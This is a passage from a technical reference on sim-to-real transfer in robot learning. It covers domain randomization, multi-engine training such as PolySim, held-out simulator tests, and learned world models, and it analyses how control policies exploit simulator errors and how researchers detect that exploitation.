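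Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, measured how memory affects a policy that makes a Fetch robot arm push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 quantities in MuJoCo over wide ranges, varying joint damping, for instance, from a fifth to twenty times its default value. They made little effort to calibrate the simulator, and the real arm moved quite differently from the simulated one given the same commands.

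The main policy used an LSTM, a neural network that updates its internal memory at every step. One comparison network saw only the current state, and another also saw the last eight states and actions. A fourth policy had neither memory nor randomization. A trial counted as a success if the puck ended within 7 centimeters of the target.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
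|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM memory, randomized | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions, randomized | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomized | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, not randomized | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The policy trained on one version of the physics did poorly even in simulation because the simulated tests varied the physics from run to run. Its total failure on the real arm is strong evidence that this task needed randomization. The evidence that memory helped is weaker. On the real arm, the LSTM policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the memoryless policy in 8 of 12, a difference that chance could produce with so few trials. The LSTM policy also did better in simulation, but by a smaller margin.

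Peng and colleagues then removed individual randomizations from the LSTM policy's training. Success on the real arm fell to 25% without sensor noise, 29% with a fixed time between actions (which stands in for delay), 48% with fixed puck friction, and 64% with fixed masses for the arm's links. They also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid. The fully randomized policy still succeeded in 91% of trials, although it had not trained with anything like the packet.

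Memory does not always help. In the comparison by Packer and colleagues, RL², a method with recurrent memory, was hard to train and did worse than ordinary algorithms given the same amount of experience.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) separated the task of recognizing the conditions from that of walking. Training took place in two phases in the RaiSim simulator, and the robot was the A1, a four-legged machine that weighs about 12 kilograms.

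In the first phase, reinforcement learning trains a walking policy that receives the true values of 17 parameters in the current version of the simulator: the size and position of the load, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground. A small network compresses these values to eight numbers, which Kumar and colleagues call the *extrinsics*.

A real robot does not have this information, so in the second phase another network learns to estimate the extrinsics from the last half second of joint readings and commands. The simulator supplies the correct values, so this is supervised learning. During this phase the robot walks using the network's estimates, including the bad early ones, so the network also learns from runs in which the robot stumbles.

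On the robot, the network updates its estimate ten times a second, while the walking policy issues a hundred commands a second. Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, under conditions that came from slightly wider ranges than in training and could change during a run.

| Policy | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the true extrinsics | 76.2% | 1.35 m |
| Estimates the extrinsics (RMA) | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
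| Randomized training, no estimate | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimates the 17 physical numbers instead | 56.5% | 1.17 m |

Using an estimate gave the policy most of the benefit of knowing the true conditions. Kumar and colleagues attribute the worse results without an estimate to caution, since that policy had to walk in a way that suits all conditions. Estimating the physical numbers directly worked worse than making no estimate. Several combinations of load and motor strength can have the same effect on the robot's movement, so the individual numbers may be impossible to recover, and they aren't needed to control the robot.

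The real A1 walked on sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It succeeded in 70% of trials down hiking-trail steps and 90% of trials across an oily patch with its feet wrapped in plastic. It also carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, twice the heaviest load in training. With adaptation switched off, it rarely fell but couldn't move forward with more than 8 kilograms.

The indoor tests had only five trials per condition. Kumar and colleagues did not run the policy trained with plain domain randomization on the real robot, to avoid damaging the robot. The real trials therefore show that this walking policy needs its estimates, but they do not test whether adaptation beats plain domain randomization outside simulation.

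The simulated ground was uneven but never soft, so the robot had to cope with a structural error when it walked on sand or a foam mattress. Kumar and colleagues argue that the estimate doesn't have to be correct as long as it leads to the right action. Soft ground may therefore have produced an estimate that matched some other simulated condition, and the response to that condition happened to work on soft ground too.

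### A theorem about randomized training

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved a limit on how much a randomized policy with memory can lose. In the simplest version, training picks one of $M$ simulators with equal probability for each run of $H$ steps, and no policy can lose more than $H$ points in a run. The real world $\xi^*$ is one of the $M$, but nobody knows which. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy $\pi_{DR}$ with the highest average return, and they compare it with the best possible policy for the real world:

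$$\text{Gap} = \max_\pi J(\pi,\xi^*) - J(\pi_{DR},\xi^*).$$

They prove that

$$\text{Gap} = O\Big(D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}\Big),$$

where $D$ bounds the expected number of steps the robot needs to get from any state to any other. The loss grows roughly with the square root of $H$, so a run four times as long costs about twice as much in total and half as much per step. If every two simulators differ clearly in what at least one action does in some state, the loss grows far more slowly still, as a power of the logarithm of $H$.

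The first step of the proof bounds the loss of $\pi_{DR}$ in any one simulator. Suppose some policy $\hat\pi$ loses at most $C$ points in every simulator, compared with the best policy for that simulator. Its losses over all $M$ simulators then add up to at most $MC$. Since $\pi_{DR}$ has the highest average return, its losses can't add up to more than those of $\hat\pi$. None of its losses is negative, so its loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches the real world, is at most $MC$.

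When the simulators differ clearly, a good $\hat\pi$ first goes to the states where they behave differently and rules out the simulators that don't fit what it observes. Once only one simulator is left, $\hat\pi$ follows the best policy for that simulator until the run ends. This takes memory, and Chen and colleagues note that without memory the loss can grow in proportion to $H$ in the worst case.

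When there are infinitely many simulators, as when friction can take any value in a range, the theorem also requires that simulators close to the real one give $\pi_{DR}$ similar returns. Training must also have a reasonable chance of drawing one of these simulators. This chance replaces the factor $1/M$ in the argument, so the bound is weaker if a very wide range makes such draws rare.

The theorem is more useful as an explanation than as a guarantee for a particular robot. With $M = 10$ and $D = 20$, and leaving out the logarithm and the unknown constant, the bound falls below $H$ only when a run exceeds 400,000 steps, which takes over an hour at a hundred steps per second. Shorter runs may still go well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

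The assumption about $D$ also excludes many real tasks. When OpenAI's robot hand dropped its block, it couldn't pick it up again, and Chen and colleagues show that the loss can be proportional to $H$ when recovery is impossible. The most important assumption is that the real world belongs to the class. If every simulator in the class leaves out air flow, none of them matches a real robot in the wind.

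### Identify the simulator, then exploit it

The policy in the proof identifies its simulator and then does whatever earns the most reward there, which may mean using a bug if the simulator has one. A policy with memory can therefore learn a separate exploit for each simulator in the family and use each one only where it works. This is this reference's own inference from the proof.

Suppose each of the ten simulators has a different bug, and each bug can be exploited by a matching trick that scores 100 in that simulator and 0 in the others. A policy without memory that always uses the same trick is plan A, with an average of 10 and a worst case of 0. A policy with memory can first identify which simulator it is in and then use the matching trick. If identifying the simulator lowers its score by 5, its average and worst case are both 95, so neither objective favors the honest plan any longer.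 On a real robot with none of the ten bugs, the policy would use the trick for whichever simulator looks most similar, and fail.

Memory also weakens the protection that wide ranges give. In the friction example from the previous section, a trick that worked in one fifteenth of the range had to earn more than 150 to beat an honest return of 10. A policy with memory can save the trick for the runs where it works. If $c$ is the cost of finding out the friction, the trick is worth learning when

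$$\frac{w}{W}\,(B-H) > c,$$

where $B$ is what the trick earns when it works and $H$ is now the honest return. With $c = 0.5$, the trick needs to earn only more than 17.5.

None of this contradicts the theorem. If the real world is one of the simulators, a policy that identifies it correctly does what works best in reality and does not use the exploits for the other simulators. The problem arises when the real world is not one of the simulators but resembles one of them.

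Peng and colleagues' results are some evidence against a large danger from policies using memory to learn separate exploits. If memory had mainly taught such exploits, the LSTM policy should have lost the most on the real arm. Its success rate fell by 2 percentage points, while those of the two randomized policies without an LSTM fell by 16 and 17. But the reward depended only on whether the puck was near the target, which left less room for exploits than a reward for speed would. The researchers also varied parameters within a single engine, so many errors were common to all versions. A policy might find it easier to tell several engines apart, for example by how an object bounces at first contact.

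Limiting the policy's memory would probably not stop it from recognizing the simulator. RMA compresses half a second of history into an estimate of eight numbers, but a single slip or bounce might be enough for that. Changing the physics during a run would help only if the changes came faster than the policy can adapt. Kumar and colleagues redrew the conditions about once every 2.5 seconds on average, which leaves a half-second estimator plenty of time.

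Testing the policy in a *held-out simulator*, one it never trained in, is a more direct check. A policy that has learned a separate exploit for each training simulator would get a high return in all of them but a much lower one in the new simulator. The check fails if the held-out simulator shares the error, or is so similar to a training simulator that the same exploit works in both.

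## Training in several physics engines at once

Randomizing one engine's parameters cannot remove a trick that works at every setting. When a policy trains in several engines, the trick has to work in enough of them to be worth learning. How much this helps depends on how much the engines actually differ, especially in how they simulate contact.

### How the engines disagree about contact

No robot simulator follows the atoms of two touching surfaces. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, explain that engines only imitate the effects of contact: it keeps bodies from passing through each other, and it takes energy out of surfaces that slide. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, state the target as three laws:

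- A contact can push two bodies apart but never pull them together, and the force is zero once they separate (the Signorini condition).
- Friction stays within the limit set by the friction coefficient (Coulomb's law).
- When surfaces slide, friction points directly against the motion (the maximum dissipation principle).

Solving all three laws at once is slow and numerically fragile, so most engines relax one of them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, groups the engines by which law they relax.

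Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both run on PhysX, which simplifies friction. For the 20-newton box on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the possible friction forces fill a circle with a radius of 10 newtons. An engine can save time by limiting friction separately along two perpendicular axes, which turns the circle into a square. The box then resists a push of up to 10 newtons along an axis but up to 14.1 newtons along the diagonal. *CLASH* (2026) adds that with this shortcut, friction may no longer line up with the direction of sliding. A running robot could learn to take corners along the diagonal, where it has 41% more grip. Drawing the friction coefficient from a wide range would not prevent this, because the diagonal has 41% more grip at every value.

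MuJoCo relaxes the Signorini condition instead. Its contacts behave a little like stiff springs, so a heavy object sinks slightly into the floor, and a sliding object feels a contact force before it touches. In the family of models to which *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* assigns MuJoCo, the gap for a sliding contact is about

$$\Delta t \cdot \mu \cdot v,$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time step, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $v$ the sliding speed. A foot that slides at 1 meter per second with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a step of 5 milliseconds would ride 2.5 millimeters above the ground. Genesis is closer to MuJoCo than to PhysX here, since its documentation describes a soft contact model very similar to MuJoCo's.

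The engines also separate overlapping bodies at different speeds. In the test with the can and the basket, Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX removed an overlap in about 2.6 milliseconds, less than one time step, while MuJoCo took about 39. When they limited PhysX to pushing bodies apart at no more than 0.1 meters per second, the share of cans it threw fell from 91% to zero. Some differences between engines therefore come from settings, which an engineer could also vary within one engine.

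The same friction settings can have different effects in different engines. *Domain Randomization*, a page from the documentation of Nvidia's ProtoMotions software, explains that MuJoCo uses the larger of two touching surfaces' friction values, while other engines can be set to average them. A foot with friction 0.4 on a floor with friction 1.0 therefore has an effective friction of 1.0 in MuJoCo and 0.7 in an engine that averages. ProtoMotions corrects for this by setting one surface's friction almost to zero and the other's to the intended effective value.

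Le Lidec and colleagues conclude that simulators "differ at their very core". To compare contact methods fairly, they rewrote the solvers of several engines on top of one shared library for motion and collision, so that only the contact calculation varied. They report that some common approximations can severely widen the reality gap.

### What the engines share

Every engine above starts from the three laws, which are a simplification. Le Lidec and colleagues call the laws hypothetical, though well tested and arguably better than the relaxed versions. An engine that follows them perfectly still treats bodies as rigid, lets them touch at only a few points, and describes each pair of surfaces by a friction coefficient, whereas rubber soles, carpet and mud do not behave that way.

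Simulators also share parts outside the contact solver. Most advance time with the integration scheme given in the first section. They need a collision routine to find contact points, and Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for generating these points, none of which gave correct results in every test. They also drive the joints with simplified motors that leave out effects such as heat and gear play.

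Adding engines doesn't correct errors in the robot's description file, which lists the links, masses, joint limits and collision shapes, because engineers usually load the same file into every engine. If the file gives the shin a mass of 2 kilograms and the real shin's mass is 2.5, every engine simulates the wrong mass. Parameter randomization can cover that error. The code for rewards and actions is usually the same in every engine too. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek games, agents could ride boxes because the movement rule let them push themselves along without touching the floor. Porting that rule to three engines would allow box riding in all three.

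Boeing and Bräunl used disagreement among simulators in 2012, but adding simulators does not reduce an error they all share, as with the risky gaits discussed earlier. Engines with different assumptions would help more than additional engines of the same type. Drake, for example, has a contact model that spreads pressure over an area instead of concentrating force at points. *Modeling the Frictional Contact of Continuum Robots with Environments through Linear Complementarity* (2026) lists both this model and Drake's ordinary point contacts.

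### PolySim

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis within one training run. Earlier software let researchers switch a task between engines, but a policy still learned in one engine at a time.

PolySim runs each engine as a separate server, so that conflicting software versions do not clash and one crashed engine does not stop the rest. A single learner sends actions to all of them, collects the resulting observations and rewards, and updates one policy. A program called the simulator router sits between them and does three jobs:

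1. It sets up the scenes to be as alike as possible, matching friction, contact settings, motor models, controller gains, gravity, time step and the robot itself.
2. It translates each engine's data into one common format for observations, actions and rewards.
3. It converts units and ranges, so that the same network output means the same joint command everywhere.

The matching removes differences that would only hinder learning, such as degrees in one engine and radians in another, but it also removes useful variation. The remaining differences come from the solvers, the integrators and whatever the router could not match, and a policy trains on only three versions of them.

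One training iteration took 2.1 seconds in Isaac Gym alone, 4.7 in Genesis alone and 5.0 with all three engines. Lei and colleagues call the extra time negligible, which is fair compared with Genesis alone, but an iteration takes 2.4 times as long as in Isaac Gym alone.

### The test in MuJoCo

Lei and colleagues trained policies to imitate 14 recorded motions of varying difficulty and then ran them in MuJoCo, which they had kept out of training. They added no parameter randomization in this test. A run failed if the average distance between the robot's body parts and their target positions ever exceeded half a meter. The table shows success rates, in parentheses where the policy had also trained in the test engine.

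| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | (100%) | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | (95.7%) | 3.6% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | (100%) | 10.0% |
| All three | (92.9%) | (100%) | 56.4% |

PolySim's main result is that training in three engines gave a success rate in MuJoCo 52.8 percentage points higher than training only in Isaac Sim, the worst single engine. The gain over Isaac Gym, the best single engine, was 6.4 points. The published rates are all consistent with 140 trials per training setup, or ten per motion. With that many trials, the three-engine policies succeeded 79 times and the Isaac Gym policies 70 times, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

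Adding an engine did not always help. Training in Isaac Sim and Genesis together gave 10.0% in MuJoCo, slightly less than training in Genesis alone. In Isaac Gym, the same pair reached 40.0%, against 4.3% and 14.3% for the two engines separately. This is the clearest sign in the table that training in two engines can have benefits that training in either one alone does not, though whether those benefits carry over depends on the engine used for the test.

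The single-engine results are hard to explain if contact equations decide transfer. Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim both use PhysX, yet policies trained in Isaac Gym succeeded in 32.1% of runs in Isaac Sim, and policies trained in Genesis did better there. Policies trained in Isaac Sim succeeded in 60.0% of runs in Genesis but 14.3% in Isaac Gym. Genesis has a contact model similar to MuJoCo's, but policies trained in Genesis still did poorly in MuJoCo. Much of the difference between these simulators probably comes from software versions, collision shapes, default settings and the handling of joints. If so, randomizing those details within one engine might provide some of the benefit PolySim gets from training in several.

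The comparison with parameter randomization covers only one of the fourteen motions, called Kobe. Policies trained with randomized parameters in Isaac Gym or in Isaac Sim succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo runs, as did a policy trained in both engines without randomization. The policy trained in both engines plus Genesis succeeded in every run. This is a large effect for one motion, but no policy was trained in Genesis with randomized parameters, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from adding Genesis.

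Training in a second engine also improved results in the first. Policies trained in Isaac Gym and Genesis kept the 100% success rate in Isaac Gym, while the average error in the position of the robot's body parts fell from 140 to 109 millimeters. The error relative to the robot's root, which ignores drift across the floor, hardly changed (from 50 to 52 millimeters), so the improvement came mostly from reduced drift.

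### One engine after another

Training in one engine and then continuing in the next takes fewer resources than training in several at once. Lei and colleagues tried this on five motions, with the engines in various orders. Compared with training in one engine, the average success rate in engines kept out of training was 3.5 points higher in Isaac Sim and 4.9 points higher in Genesis, but lower in Isaac Gym and MuJoCo. When Isaac Gym was one of the training stages, policies trained in three engines in turn did 10.7 points worse in Isaac Gym than policies trained in two.

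They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. When training ends in Genesis, nothing rewards the policy for keeping what worked in Isaac Gym. The policy may also learn exploits in the last engine that earlier stages would have discouraged. Parallel training uses data from every engine in each update, so neither problem arises in the same way.

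Transferring the behavior instead of the policy can avoid some of this. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) first learned humanoid movements in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's training software for Isaac Sim, then trained a new policy in MuJoCo to imitate them. The MuJoCo model included the robot's closed mechanical linkages and had been carefully fitted to the hardware. The resulting policy ran on the robot without further training. Because this policy was trained only in the more accurate engine, it avoids direct exposure to Isaac Lab's physics, but any error left in the MuJoCo model can still affect the robot.

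### PolySim on the real robot

Lei and colleagues also ran PolySim policies on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and report that every one worked without further training. They give no number of trials, no success rate and no result for a policy trained in a single engine. For these policies they also used parameter randomization, which they had left out of the main MuJoCo test. The hardware runs show that multi-engine training can produce a policy that works on a robot, but not that it works better than single-engine training. All the measured evidence for PolySim comes from transfer between simulators.

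### A theorem about mixed engines

Lei and colleagues offer a proof that a mixture of engines has a smaller reality gap than any single engine. They represent each engine $i$ by a rule $T_i$ that gives the probability of each next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and the mixture by

$$T_Q(\cdot \mid s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, T_i(\cdot \mid s,a),$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to one. They then bound the reality gap by a constant times the largest distance, over all states and actions, between the engine's prediction and the real next state. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the probability to turn one prediction into the other. If some mixture lies closer to reality than every single engine does, its bound is smaller.

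That "if" is the main assumption, and it is harder to satisfy than it looks. When reality and the engines each produce one definite next state, as a rigid-body simulator normally does, a mixture's distance from reality is the weighted average of the engines' distances, which is never less than the smallest. For example, if engine A puts the foot 1 centimeter too far left and engine B puts it 1 centimeter too far right, an equal mixture puts it in one of those two places, still 1 centimeter off. PolySim's diagram instead draws the engines as points around reality, so that a blend of them lands near the middle.

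A mixture can still win when the engines are wrong in different situations:

| Situation | Error of engine A | Error of engine B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 1 mm | 9 mm | 5 mm |
| Landing after a jump | 9 mm | 1 mm | 5 mm |
| Largest error | 9 mm | 9 mm | 5 mm |

If both engines are also off by 9 millimeters on soft ground, the largest error of any mixture is 9 millimeters and the advantage disappears. The assumption therefore excludes shared errors, where a guarantee would be most useful. It also concerns the best possible weights, which nobody knows without real-world measurements.

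The proof has another weak step, because a smaller upper bound does not by itself mean a smaller gap. Lei and colleagues connect the two by saying that the bound for a single engine is tight, meaning that some policy reaches it. They call this tightness standard and do not derive it for their robots.

The mixture in the theorem picks an engine anew at every step, but PolySim keeps each training run in one engine. Suppose engine A pushes the robot 1 centimeter left at every step and engine B pushes it 1 centimeter right. Over 100 steps, a mixture that switches at random drifts about 10 centimeters, because most of the pushes cancel, while a run that stays in one engine drifts a full meter. A policy that never corrects its course could do well in the theorem's mixture and fail in every training run. Training is therefore the stricter test in this example, and it would teach the policy to steer.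 But staying in one engine also gives a policy with memory time to recognize which engine it is in and exploit that engine's errors.

For training as PolySim does it, a simpler bound holds. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in engine $i$ and $J_0(\pi)$ its return on the robot. Then

$$\Big|J_0(\pi) - \sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_i w_i\,\big|J_0(\pi) - J_i(\pi)\big|.$$

The gap between a policy's average performance across the engines and its real performance is at most the average of the engines' separate gaps. That average may be larger than the gap of the most accurate engine. The combined gap can be much smaller than the average if one engine overrates the policy and another underrates it. But optimization favors policies that several engines overrate, so an engineer can't count on the errors canceling for the policy that training selects.

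### Testing in an engine the policy has never seen

Humanoid researchers now commonly use MuJoCo as the PolySim experiment did, as a test engine kept out of training. *HERO* (2026), for example, describes a policy for controlling a humanoid's hands that trains in Isaac Gym or Isaac Sim and must pass a test in MuJoCo before it runs on hardware. The test takes little time and cannot break the robot.

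A policy that gets extra grip from a square friction limit should receive less reward in an engine without that flaw. Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* gives a related reason for keeping simulated data out of the company's initial training for now: if a model is trained and tested in the same simulation, a better score might only mean a closer fit to that simulation.

A policy that fails in the new engine, or on the robot, may have exploited errors in the training engine, or the physics may simply differ. The new engine may also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues' flying cans, for example, would have made a sound policy trained in MuJoCo fail when tested in PhysX. An engineer needs to look at the failed runs before blaming the policy.

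Passing a test in a second simulator shows only that the policy works under that test's conditions, which researchers sometimes have to simplify. In *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), researchers trained a policy in PhysX to grasp mugs by the handle, then ran it in another engine, Newton, without retraining. To get stable contacts in Newton, they replaced the finger pads and the handle with simpler collision shapes. Once both sides of the gripper touched the handle, a fixed routine lifted the mug. This tests whether the policy reaches the handle and closes the gripper at the right moment, but it gives little evidence about whether the grip depended on how PhysX treats detailed shapes.

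The bigger limit is still the errors that engines share, since a policy that relies on perfect motors passes in any engine that models them that way. One remedy is to add the missing effect to the test engine. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports such a test for walking policies trained in Isaac Gym. In MuJoCo, the researchers gave the joints a springy stiffness that training had not included and commanded the robot to walk at 0.8 meters per second. Of the three policies trained with ordinary parameter randomization, two collapsed and the third stood still. Other tests added soft ground and changed the feet. Such changes make the second engine more useful, but someone first has to think of the effect, as Jakobi did with his maze.

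Testing repeatedly in the same engine also makes the test less reliable. If a team trains twenty policies and keeps the one that scores best in MuJoCo, it is optimizing against MuJoCo, and the winner's score tends to be too high, as with any score used for selection. The team can reduce this bias by choosing among policies in one engine and reserving another for a single final test.

A few real trials make simulated scores more informative. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that runs the same policy in matched simulated and real trials, estimates the simulator's error, and corrects the score from a much larger set of simulated trials by that amount. Suppose a policy succeeds in 88% of 1,000 simulated runs, and in 40 matched pairs it succeeds 90% of the time in simulation and 75% on the robot. The difference is 15 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 73%. Because the correction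 is based on real trials, it also covers errors that all the engines share. According to *Physical AI*, it holds only for the policies and conditions measured, and a policy that has since learned a new exploit needs new real trials.

### Digital siblings for self-driving cars

A second simulator can also help in testing driving software. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues ran a lane-keeping system in two general-purpose driving simulators, which they called digital siblings. They generated test roads in each simulator, ran them in the other as well, and reported a failure only when the two agreed. Together, the two simulators predicted failures in a third simulation, a detailed model of a small physical car, better than either did alone. Because the third was also a simulation, the result does not measure agreement with a real car.

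Counting a failure only when both simulators report it suits a team that wants to avoid false alarms. If each simulator wrongly reports a failure on 10% of harmless roads and correctly reports 80% of real failures, and their mistakes are independent, this rule raises false alarms on only 1% of harmless roads but catches only 64% of real failures. Counting a failure when *either* simulator reports one catches 96%, but raises false alarms on 19% of harmless roads. The second rule is usually better for a robot about to run on hardware for the first time, since a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time and a missed failure can destroy the robot. Neither rule detects a failure that both simulators miss for the same reason.

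## Randomizing learned simulators

Parameter randomization and multi-engine training both start from hand-written physics engines, which don't exist for some tasks. Researchers can instead train a neural network on recordings of a system to predict what happens next, then train the policy inside that network. Such a *learned simulator* has no friction coefficient to vary, and policies can exploit its errors more easily than those of a physics engine.

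### How a network takes the place of a physics engine

Each entry in the recordings holds a state $s$, an action $a$ and the state $s'$ that followed. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the recorded next states as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log T_\theta(s' \mid s,a).$$

To simulate, the program gives the network a starting state and the policy's action, draws the next state from the network's prediction, and feeds that state back in with the policy's next action. This chain of predictions is a *rollout*. Because each prediction starts from the previous one, a small error can grow over the rollout.

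The recordings constrain the network only near the states and actions they contain. Suppose a network is trained on recordings of the box on the table being pushed with forces between 5 and 15 newtons. It still predicts a new position for a 60-newton push, but another network that fits the recordings equally well may predict a very different one. A physics engine may also be wrong about a 60-newton push, but it applies the same law of motion as it does at 15 newtons.

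Optimization drives policies toward these gaps. The simulator's errors are small within the recorded range, so a policy gains little from exploiting them there, but they can become large as the policy moves away from the data. This is another case of simulation optimization bias.

### Fireballs that never came

In *World Models* (2018) and a shorter conference paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber replaced part of the video game Doom with a neural network. The player stands in a room and dodges fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

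Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player dies. An evolutionary search then trained a controller with only 1,088 weights to survive as long as possible in the game simulated by the second network.

In early attempts, the controller moved in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing in some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller made it vanish by moving, which is impossible in the real game. The controller had an unusual advantage because its inputs included the predicting network's hidden state, the internal memory the network uses to compute what comes next. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to a player who can read the game engine's memory.

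Their remedy was to make the imagined game more random. The network predicts a mixture of possible next states, for example one in which a monster fires and one in which it doesn't. A number called the *temperature*, $\tau$, controls how the program draws from the mixture. In the usual scheme, a possibility to which the network gives probability $p_i$ comes up with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}.$$

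If the network predicts a 10% chance that the monster fires, the monster practically never fires at a temperature of 0.1, fires 10% of the time at 1, and about 16% at 1.3. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each one 100 times in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the imagined game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
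| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored almost perfectly in the imagined game but slightly worse than random play in the real one. At 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it needed no trick to score well and had nothing to learn from. At 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training.

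Too much randomness lowered the real score, which fell by 31% when the temperature rose from 1.15 to 1.30. However, the standard deviation across runs also fell, from 556 to 139. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by comparing scores in the real game, which a team that cannot test on the real system could not do. Raising the temperature also leaves the network itself unchanged, so an agent can still gain from a trick that works whatever the random draws are.

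### Switching off parts of the network

Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, applied domain randomization to a learned simulator using *dropout*. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units for each training example so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Wellmer and Kwok left it on while the controller practiced and drew a new selection at every time step. Each selection makes the network predict slightly differently, so one trained network provides a practically unlimited number of simulators.

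They tested this on the Doom task and on a car-racing game, where a controller trained directly in the game scored 885. All the controllers in the table trained only in imagined games and then played the real ones.

| What the controller practiced in | Doom | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random play) | 210 | −53 |
| One network, as in *World Models* | 849 | 388 |
| Many dropout variants, averaged into one prediction | 798 | −53 |
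| Two separately trained networks, one per run | – | 402 |
| Many dropout variants, a new one at every step | 933 | 610 |

In the racing game, the gain over a single network is large, but it depends on variation. The controller in the row with averaged predictions practiced with the same kind of dropout, but the program merged the variants into one average simulator, and the controller drove no better than a random one. When a network was trained with dropout and then used without it, the resulting controller was similarly poor, scoring −36.

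Prediction error on unused racing data was higher for the dropout network than for the ordinary network (3.57 against 3.10), yet the dropout network's controllers drove better. Wellmer and Kwok credit the variety of simulators that the controllers practiced in.

The results on Doom are weaker. The gain over a single network was about 10%, and the score stayed below the 1,092 that Ha and Schmidhuber reported for the best temperature. Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce that score. When they kept each variant fixed for a whole run instead of changing it at every step, the Doom score fell to 786, below the single network's score. They attribute this to the smaller number of variants. As in PolySim's training, a simulator that stays the same for a whole run may also let a controller with memory adapt to it.

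Training two separate networks hardly helped in the racing game, and switching between them at every step lowered the score to −77. Each network stores its memory in its own form, so a controller that reads this memory has to learn both forms. The test used only two networks, so it is weak evidence about larger groups. Both studies also used games as their "real" environments, so neither measures transfer to a physical machine.

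### Policies that fell in every physics test

The Robotic World Model, a more recent learned simulator, is a network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from its joint measurements and commands. Its developers train walking policies on 100-step (two-second) runs predicted by the network. In a follow-up, they gave the network five separate outputs and subtracted the disagreement among them from the reward, to keep policies away from states where its predictions are unreliable.

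Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt this network from the published code and trained it on the ten recorded episodes the developers had released. Singh then trained policies inside the rebuilt networks and tested them in a MuJoCo model of the robot. The developers' own walking policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that model, so walking is possible there.

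The recordings cover 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground and contain no falls. Policies trained in three rebuilt single-output networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes but in all 80 MuJoCo episodes. Their imagined returns were 3.79 to 5.13, higher than the 2.07 of a policy trained in the developers' released network, even though that policy fell in only 10% of its MuJoCo episodes.

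Singh also found that the imagined states and commands of the failed policies lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy. For the policy trained in the released network, the ratio was 1.9. Given the true history leading up to a real fall, the rebuilt networks predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. Together with the high imagined returns, these results are good evidence that the policies failed by exploiting the networks' errors and not merely because of ordinary mismatch.

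A disagreement penalty did not fix the rebuilt version. Singh trained a network with five outputs on the same recordings. One policy from it stood still, and another fell in every episode.

These results do not show that the developers' method fails. The rebuilt networks learned from 0.13% of the 6 million transitions that the developers report, and those with a single output had no disagreement penalty. The audit has one author, covers one gait, and tests policies in a physics model that Singh built by hand, not on hardware.

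Missing falls may not be the whole explanation either. Singh generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo, including heavily disturbed and random motion, and trained new five-output networks on them. Policies trained in these networks still did not walk. In one network, imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 because the penalty for disagreement outweighed the reward for walking, so the policy learned to end the episode at once. Singh traces part of the failure to badly scaled inputs and too little training.

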